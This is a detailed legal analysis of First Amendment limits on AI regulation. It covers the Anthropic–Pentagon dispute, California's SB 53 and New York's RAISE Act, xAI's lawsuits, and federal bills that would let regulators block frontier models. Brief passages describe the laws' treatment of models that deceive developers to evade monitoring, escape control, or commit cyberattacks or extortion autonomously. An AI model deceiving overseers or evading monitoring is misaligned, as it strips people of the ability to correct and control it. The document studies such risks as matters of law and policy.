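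Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same years of cooperation. She reasoned that the two limits could not explain the punishment because the Pentagon had long tolerated them. Katsas applied the same reasoning to the advocacy. Neither inference is conclusive, because the Pentagon began to demand all lawful uses at about the same time as the disagreement became public. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's account, while Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's.

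The courts also divided the burden of proof differently, which can decide a case when officials have mixed motives. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Under Lin's test, once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial factor, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway.

Lin also reviewed more measures than the D.C. Circuit, which considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A failed negotiation over contract terms explains that exclusion fairly well, but it does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why defense contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for these broader measures. Whether the formal designation was retaliatory is harder to decide, and the two rulings conflict more directly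 on it.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government also appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but as of August that appeal was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

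### How the dispute differs from *TikTok*

Lin's order does not cite *TikTok*, but the two cases differ in several ways that could explain why the government's security claim succeeded in one and failed before Lin:

| | *TikTok* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Congress, by large bipartisan majorities | The President and the Secretary of War |
| Who controlled the company | A parent company subject to Chinese law | Americans, with no foreign adversary involved |
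| Preparation | Years of investigation and negotiation | A three-day ultimatum, then a four-page memorandum |
| Stated reason | Keeping users' data from China | Distrust of a company whose ideology officials attacked |

The executive acted alone, which mattered legally. Officials have only the powers that Congress or the Constitution gives them, and the government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Judges also examine an official's motives more readily than a legislature's. If Congress had passed a law excluding Anthropic from defense contracts, a court would have started with the law's text and justification, and retaliation would have been much harder to prove. But courts can still defer to the executive when it acts alone, as the D.C. Circuit's decision shows.

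Foreign control mattered under the older statute, which requires an "adversary", and in Lin's separate ruling that the government had denied Anthropic due process, but it is not part of the test for retaliation. Lin noted that the usual targets of such designations are foreign actors without due process rights, whereas Anthropic is an American company entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Even so, the D.C. Circuit had held in August that the government owed advance notice to Hesai, which it had labeled a Chinese military company. Foreign control probably helps a government most by giving it a reason for distrust unrelated to speech.

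Lin treated the speed of the decision as evidence that officials had settled on the result first and looked for reasons afterward. Speed alone did not make the decision unlawful, since neither statute requires years of study and a real emergency could justify acting within a day. The long negotiations with TikTok likewise mattered as evidence of what officials had considered.

The officials' stated hostility was the most important difference for Lin. Some members of Congress had also criticized TikTok's content, but data security gave the Supreme Court a neutral reason to uphold the Act. Lin found no comparable reason in the government's case against Anthropic, though the D.C. Circuit majority thought the refused contract term provided one.

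Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects a company's advocacy for limits on military AI, but neither held that it requires the Pentagon to accept those limits in a contract. Anthropic would have had a much weaker case if the Pentagon had quietly let their agreement end and bought another company's model.

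## California's and New York's frontier AI safety laws

California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies since January 1, 2026, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Anthropic chose to explain publicly why it limits military uses of Claude, but these laws make disclosure mandatory, and a developer can argue that a state is forcing it to speak. Different precedents apply to TikTok's complaint, which was that Congress would stop it from speaking.

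### What the two laws require

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with text largely copied from SB 53.

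Both laws therefore cover the same companies, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended bill from the New York State Senate show. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. The main duties are:

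- **Safety framework.** A large developer must publish and follow a document describing how it tests whether its models could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- **Transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, listing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results.
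- **Internal-use summaries.** Large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The default is every three months.
- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must tell the state about critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

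A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

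Most critical safety incidents involve actual harm, such as a theft of model weights that leads to a death. But a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The laws still differ in a few ways:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
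| Ordinary incident reports | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
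| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts |

New York's original penalties were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In both states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and only from large developers. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* notes that New York can also fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration statement.

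Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet or lets officials block a release because they think a model is too dangerous. But a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, which gives it some reason to promise little.

### Why *TikTok* is a poor fit

One reason the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to the Act was that TikTok could not avoid it by changing its speech. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to speak on subjects the state chooses. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts usually treat a law requiring someone to say something specific as content based, because it dictates the content of their speech. Such laws face strict scrutiny by default.

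The data-collection rationale doesn't help the states either, because they can't specify which risk disclosures they want from developers without referring to the disclosures' subject matter.

*TikTok* is more relevant to the parts of these laws that regulate conduct. For example, SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and a state can defend that rule without mentioning any idea it wants to promote or suppress. The duty to follow a published framework also concerns conduct, though a developer would object that the state forced it to write the framework in the first place.

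### When a state may make a company speak

Many laws require companies to disclose information, such as the ingredients in food or the risks of an investment. Courts might strike down most of these laws if they always applied strict scrutiny. They avoid this mainly by treating the disclosures as commercial speech, which receives less protection. The core of commercial speech is speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, but courts disagree about how much else the category includes.

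Courts apply two tests to commercial speech. *Central Hudson* (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny, requires a rule to directly advance a substantial government interest without being more extensive than necessary. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) is more lenient. It allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The lawyer in that case had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court held that the state could require him to add that they might owe court costs.

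In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court made *Zauderer* harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against two of the state's reporting laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's social media company challenged one of them, which required platforms to report how they handled categories of posts such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, but they suggested that a state could require a platform to disclose its existing moderation policies.

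The other case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned a law that made online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny again, because the law required companies to give their opinion on what was harmful.

A disclosure can be controversial for scientific as well as political reasons. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Yet in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose the user to more radiation than federal guidelines allow, despite a similar disagreement. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that make a company criticize its own product than of those that explain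 how the product works.

### Publishing a safety framework

California would probably defend the duty to publish a safety framework by first arguing that the framework is commercial speech. A bank choosing between two models might well want to know how each developer tests for dangerous behavior. But a framework is not an advertisement, and SB 53's findings are mostly about protecting the public from catastrophes. The bank's interest therefore looks secondary, so a developer can more easily argue that strict scrutiny applies.

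If a court accepted that the framework was commercial speech, it would ask whether the disclosure was factual and uncontroversial. The suggestion in *X Corp.* about existing policies helps California, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and does not require anyone to say that a model is unsafe. A company that thinks the risk is negligible can publish a framework explaining why.

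A developer would argue that it must write about ten topics the state chose, using the state's definition of catastrophic risk, and that experts disagree about how likely such catastrophes are. Under the rulings on acrylamide and glyphosate warnings, that disagreement might keep a court from applying *Zauderer*. But those warnings told customers that a product might cause cancer, while a developer's framework can describe what the company does without taking a position on the disputed danger.

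The developer has a better case against the public summaries of risk assessments. If its tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must publish a summary of that result, which requires judging how dangerous the model's answers were. The reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required a similar judgment. California could argue that the developer is reporting the results of its own tests, and that the law defines harm by deaths and damage rather than by whether an answer is offensive or misleading. That argument is reasonable, but the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions make it hard to predict whether judges would accept it.

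The laws let developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what they removed and why. Allowing these redactions would help the states show that the burden is not excessive, whichever commercial-speech test applied.

### Confidential incident reports

The states could defend incident reports more easily. If someone stole a model's weights and used them to sabotage a hospital, killing a patient, the developer would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved internal use of the model. Most of this is factual. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so the developer does not have to broadcast a message it disagrees with. The states later publish only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

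Confidentiality does not entirely remove the First Amendment problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, California pointed out that the risk reports would stay confidential, but the Ninth Circuit replied that the state was still compelling businesses to create them. A confidential report to a state agency is also harder to describe as commercial speech, since no customer will read it.

The content of the report probably matters more than who reads it. A report that a theft led to a patient's death resembles the accident reports employers and airlines already file, and judges are unlikely to apply strict scrutiny to all of those. The confidential summaries of internal-use risks are more vulnerable to challenge because they contain forecasts about what might go wrong, as the child-safety reports did. The duty to report a deceptive model falls in between, because the deception is an event but the developer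 must judge how much it raises the risk of catastrophe.

The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind the federal courts in New York, so courts could rule differently on the two laws even where their wording is the same.

### xAI's suit over training data

The Ninth Circuit may soon clarify how these rules apply to AI. In December 2025 xAI sued over AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, arguing that the law was content based and should face strict scrutiny, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but his reasoning was less favorable to California than the result.

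Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries would help people compare models on the market. He was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He found it too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim.

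xAI also argued that the law's real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias in training data. It cited a legislative analysis that mentioned bias, but Bernal noted that the language came from a supporter's testimony, not from a legislator or the law itself. TikTok had better evidence of a content-based motive, from the Act's own supporters in Congress, and it still lost.

California argues on appeal that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18, 2026, to reverse Bernal's order. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28 and that the law remains in force.

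Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting California, thinks such a ruling is unlikely but wants to prevent it because it could invalidate so many laws.

The warning is justified, because a safety framework has less to do with a customer's choice than a summary of training data does. If the Ninth Circuit decides that even the summaries required by AB 2013 are not commercial speech, California will struggle to persuade a court that SB 53's frameworks are. But even if the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 because it helps customers compare products, a developer could still argue that SB 53 serves a different purpose.

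### Suits against limits on what AI produces

xAI has had more success against a Minnesota law on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photo did not. Companies can face civil penalties of up to $500,000. All but one of the legislators who voted supported the law, which took effect on August 1, 2026.

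xAI sued a few days earlier, calling the law an "overbroad, content-based ban", as CBS News reported. Minnesota says it is narrowly tailored to curb nonconsensual sexual images, according to Scarcella. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law without deciding the First Amendment question, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports. He thought xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. If the company had really feared such harm, he wrote, it would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

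The Eighth Circuit put Minnesota's nudification ban on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). So neither court has said what level of scrutiny applies.

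xAI is probably right that the law is content based, since it defines the forbidden images by what they show. That does not make the law unconstitutional. The harm to the person in the photo is serious, and Judge Frank noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in preventing it. But Minnesota would have to win under strict scrutiny or persuade the courts that the First Amendment does not protect these images. *TikTok* offers little help with either argument.

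Other suits are at different stages:

- xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act on April 9, 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. A judge later halted the law, in the same week that the Justice Department joined xAI's side, as Frieth, in *Judge Halts Colorado AI Law After First Amendment Challenge*, reported.
- Musk's X Corp. challenged a different Minnesota law, on election deepfakes, under the First Amendment and a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, according to PYMNTS. A judge later narrowed that suit. In January 2025 she had refused to block the law for two other challengers, MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports. One had labeled his videos as parody and so lacked standing, and the other had waited too long. They appealed.

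These cases show that a state can win early rulings for reasons unrelated to free speech, such as a company's delay in suing. Other legislatures can't tell from such rulings whether their own laws are constitutional.

### Montana's ban on TikTok

Montana's experience suggests that a state would not receive the deference that the Supreme Court gave Congress on China. In May 2023, almost a year before Congress acted, Montana passed SB 419, which banned TikTok in the state. TikTok and several users sued in *Alario v. Knudsen*.

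Judge Donald Molloy blocked the ban on November 30, 2023, before it took effect. According to Lawfare, he found that it probably violated the First Amendment, interfered with interstate commerce and conflicted with federal law. He did not need to apply strict scrutiny, because he thought the ban would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

Montana described the ban as an ordinary use of its power to protect residents. Its appeal brief cited a "common sense consumer protection purpose", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Montana’s TikTok Ban Goes Before the Ninth Circuit*. Molloy thought that the legislature was more interested in China's role in TikTok than in Montana's consumers, and that a state has no authority to conduct foreign policy. The law's text also undermined the data-protection argument. In it, the legislature criticized TikTok for failing to remove certain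 content, according to *Alario v. Knudsen*, an account by FIRE, a free-speech group that filed a brief against the ban.

No appeals court reviewed this reasoning. Montana's appeal had been on hold since May 2024 while the federal dispute continued, KPAX reports. SB 419 contained a clause that voided the ban if a foreign adversary no longer controlled TikTok. After TikTok formed its joint venture, both sides agreed that the clause applied, and they ended the case on February 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drops Montana-Ban Challenge After Joint-Venture Formation* (2026). Molloy's order is therefore a trial judge's preliminary view, written before the Supreme Court upheld the federal Act.

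The Supreme Court's decision weakens Molloy's ruling on some points, since the justices accepted data security as a good reason to force a sale. It does not weaken his point about foreign affairs, since Montana has neither a foreign policy nor the intelligence agencies that helped justify deference to federal officials. Lawfare wrote after the 2023 ruling that Molloy's reasoning suggested a federal ban would do well in court, which proved correct.

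California and New York have mostly avoided Montana's mistake. Their laws apply to American and foreign developers alike and do not mention China. They cite national security mainly as a reason to let developers redact documents or to limit what officials share. Their stated aim is to protect people from weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and public safety is traditionally a state responsibility.

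Courts' deference to federal officials on national security could even work against the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". If federal officials told a court that SB 53 was weakening the country against China, California would have to ask the judges to doubt them.

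### Forecasts without a foreign adversary

The states have a better argument in the *Turner* cases, where the Supreme Court's deference to Congress's predictions did not depend on a foreign threat. The Court thought legislators were better equipped than judges to gather evidence and predict how a fast-changing industry would behave, which is also true of a state legislature studying AI. The Court also deferred out of respect for Congress as an equal branch of the federal government, and that reason does not apply to states. But in *Paxton* it gave Texas similar freedom to choose how to keep children off pornography websites.

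Under *Turner*, California would need substantial evidence of a serious risk, not proof that an AI model will kill 50 people. SB 53's findings are rather thin on this point. The legislature wrote that "there is concern" about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and cited hearing testimony and an expert report that the governor commissioned. The state could add newer evidence in court, as the government did between the two *Turner* decisions. Because the law mainly asks for information, the state could also defend it with a less certain prediction of harm than it would need for a ban on releasing models. If a danger is uncertain, the state has a reason to ask the companies testing for it what they have found.

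But this argument depends on avoiding strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, California cited *Turner* to defend its restrictions on violent video games, arguing that its legislature could rely on conflicting studies to predict harm to children. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. California could invoke *Turner* for SB 53's conduct rules, and probably for its disclosures if a court reviewed them under *Central Hudson*. If the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to the disclosures, as it did to the reports in *X Corp.*, the state will have to prove its case without deference to its legislature's predictions.

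## Federal proposals to control American frontier models

California and New York do not let officials block the release of a model they consider too dangerous. Congress is considering bills that would allow this, and they would apply mainly to American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. No foreign adversary controls those companies, so a court reviewing such a law would have to decide how much of the reasoning in *TikTok* applies.

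### The three bills

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

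- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff introduced this bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would evaluate the models.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also have to report incidents, and they would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
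- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on November 19. It also relies on independent evaluators, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it would let CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, make a company obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

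*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Earlier drafts would instead have limited state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have combined such limits with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

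The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills.

### How an emergency order would work

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act shows in detail how a power to block models might operate. It had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unlike the revision, it would have overridden state laws such as SB 53. Under the text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model as follows:

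1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The largest developers must hire an independent evaluator, which has 72 hours to alert the Secretary if it finds such a risk.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing inside the department. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
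4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The judge can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

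A company that disobeyed the order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeyed it could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

### One statute with four justifications

Suppose Congress passes a single statute that covers any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the July bill. It gives developers four duties, each with its own justification:

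| Duty | Justification | Content neutral? | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard unreleased weights against theft | Foreign states could steal them | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny at most |
| Keep models from carrying out attacks without human direction | Models could hack systems or escape control | Yes, if the duty covers only what models do | Intermediate scrutiny at most |
| Stop models from giving weapons instructions | Users could carry out attacks | No | Strict scrutiny, unless the instructions are unprotected speech |
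| Keep models' persuasiveness below a set limit | Models could change millions of people's opinions | No | Strict scrutiny |

A rule requiring developers to protect model weights from theft with locked server rooms and vetted staff would apply whether a model writes poetry or malware. If a developer doesn't want to publish its weights, the rule wouldn't stop it from saying anything, so a court might find that the First Amendment does not apply.

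The government can cite harms from the theft of a model without mentioning any particular answer the model gives. A foreign army can use a stolen model to write software and run its logistics, and the developer loses a commercial secret that cost billions of dollars to produce. A developer could object that officials worry about theft only because of the information the thief could get from the model. That objection would be good if the government feared only that a foreign state would read the model's answers about viruses.

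**Harmful autonomous actions.** The July bill covers models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Breaking into a hospital's network, for example, is conduct rather than expression. Extortion consists partly of words, but the First Amendment does not protect extortion by a person, and a developer could hardly claim more protection for extortion by a model.

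The justification would no longer be content-neutral if the duty extended to explanations. When a security engineer asks a model how a known attack works, the model produces an answer for a person to read. A statute that banned the answer would restrict content, even if Congress labeled the ban a regulation of autonomous behavior.

**Weapons instructions.** Officials can't enforce this duty without reading what the model wrote. The July bill counts a model's help with weapons only if it "is not publicly available", so someone would have to compare the answer with what is in libraries and online. That limit would help the government show that the law was narrowly tailored, but the law still wouldn't be content-neutral because, like the ban on training terrorist groups in *Humanitarian Law Project*, it would depend on what the speech teaches.

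The government might argue that the ability to design a weapon is a property of the machine, like a car's top speed. That argument works for a model that operates laboratory equipment, because the equipment does the same thing whether or not anyone reads the model's output. But if the model only answers questions, its dangerous capability is its ability to convey certain information.

**Persuasion.** In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court held that listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulation. A Georgia county had based the price of a parade permit partly on the expected cost of policing the crowd. A limit on persuasion depends on listeners' reactions even more directly, since a model violates it by changing their minds. Applying the limit equally to arguments for and against gun control therefore may not make it content-neutral.

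The persuasion duty would probably fail strict scrutiny. Changing people's minds is one of the main purposes of political speech, and Congress could pursue narrower aims by punishing fraud or requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines. The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves persuasion out.

### Applying the mixed-justification test

In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court asked whether Congress would have passed the challenged provisions for data security alone. A court applying that test to the four-part statute would have to ask the question about each duty separately. Congress would plausibly have required developers to guard their model weights even if it had never considered persuasion. But concern about theft alone would not have led Congress to limit how persuasive a chatbot can be, because a less persuasive model is just as easy to steal.

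The Court found a connection between TikTok's algorithm and Americans' data, but the duty to limit persuasion has no comparable connection to theft. A court would therefore probably strike down that duty, and perhaps the one on weapons instructions, and leave the other two in force if they could work on their own.

The test would be harder to apply if Congress replaced the four duties with a single rule that no developer may release a model posing an unacceptable risk, because all four justifications would then support the same rule. A court would look for evidence that Congress would have adopted the rule for the two neutral reasons alone, such as a committee report that dealt mostly with theft and hacking. The size and makeup of the vote could matter too, because a law that passed on party lines would lack the bipartisan support that the Court cited in *TikTok*. Of the three current proposals,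 only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

Even if the general rule survived, a developer could challenge how officials applied it. If the Commerce Department blocked a model because it explained how to make nerve gas, the department could not defend that decision by citing Congress's separate concern about theft. The July bill would have made such disputes easier to resolve by requiring each order to describe the circumstances that created the risk, so a judge could see which justification the government was relying on.

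### Why weight security comes closest to the data-collection rationale

In *TikTok*, the government wanted to keep Americans' data from a foreign adversary, and its concern did not depend on what users posted. A duty to secure model weights has a similar purpose that also does not depend on content. The duty addresses the danger directly, as TikTok's sale did, because an adversary can't run a model without its weights. It burdens speech much less, because a developer can secure its weights and keep its chatbot running.

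The main difference is that Chinese law let the Chinese government demand ByteDance's data, while a foreign state has to break into an American developer's systems or recruit an insider. Congress would therefore need evidence about how well developers protect their weights and who is trying to steal them. Congress could also point out that a stolen copy of the weights cannot be recalled.

Weight security cannot justify most of the other restrictions in the bills:

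- It does not justify controlling a chatbot's answers, because a customer who asks a question over the internet never receives the weights.
- It does not justify blocking the release of a chatbot that runs on the developer's own well-protected servers.
- It gives only weak support to the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities. A more capable model is a more attractive target, but Congress could require better security without stopping the developer from improving it.

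National-security concerns might justify some checks on customers. A foreign company can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the benefit of stealing the weights. Congress could probably require developers to verify the identity of very large customers. Requiring identification from every user, including students who want help with algebra, would burden far more speech than is needed to prevent this kind of copying.

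The hardest case is a developer that wants to publish its weights. Foreign states could download them, so the security justification still applies and remains content-neutral. But a ban would prevent publication and also deny the model to American researchers. The government would have to show that keeping the model from an adversary justified those harms, and it could hardly do so if the adversary already had a comparable model.

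### Export controls on code and weights

Courts considered a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government required a license to export strong encryption software. Posting such software on the internet generally counted as exporting it, but mailing a printed book of the same code abroad did not.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code was expressive, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas precisely to one another. The panel struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and provided no court review. The ruling is no longer binding, because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. The government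 relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code but would need a license to export it electronically. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because code also makes a computer do things. Citing *Turner*, it said the government must show that the harms it fears are real. It sent the case back because the regulations had changed.

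Neither case directly decides whether weights, which people can't read as they read source code, are speech. *Junger* is more useful to Congress, because it allows that national security could justify restricting even code that people can read. *Bernstein* is more useful to developers, but its reasoning best fits a researcher who wants to publish weights for others to study. It is much less useful to a company that wants to sell its weights privately to one foreign customer.

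In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, and published weights were exempt. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

That left the general export rules, which restrict transfers of technology to embargoed countries, companies on the government's restricted lists and certain weapons programs, but mostly exempt published technology. So an American company may need a license to send its weights to a listed Chinese firm, but generally not to post the same file online. This distinction makes little sense as a way to keep models from China, though it avoids the First Amendment dispute that a ban on publication would cause.

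### Approval before release

The encryption rules failed in *Bernstein* because they were a prior restraint, a rule or order that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterward. An official who refuses to license a newspaper article keeps the public from reading it and may never have to explain the refusal to a judge, whereas a prosecution comes after the public has read the article and requires the government to prove its case at trial.

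Congress has previously considered requiring approval for AI models. A 2025 bill would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a program run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The MONITOR Act would create a similar requirement under the Commerce Department.

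Some approval requirements are not prior restraints on speech. New drugs and aircraft need regulators' approval before sale, and AI models can also cause physical harm. But unlike drugs and aircraft, chatbots help people learn about history and draft speeches. An order blocking a chatbot's release prevents all of its future answers, including the harmless ones, so courts would probably look closely at the grounds on which officials could refuse approval.

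In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state law that made theaters submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and Maryland conceded that the board would have approved it. The Court ruled for him anyway because the procedure was unconstitutional. It held that a film licensing scheme needs these safeguards:

1. The censor must either issue the license within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop the film.
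2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must decide promptly.

The censor also has the burden of proving that the film is unprotected.

The rule is looser when officials don't judge content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people. Organizers of rallies to legalize marijuana argued that the city had to go to court whenever it refused a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because officials could refuse permits only for reasons such as a scheduling conflict or damage to the park. The city still needed clear standards and effective court review, and it had both, partly because officials had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal.

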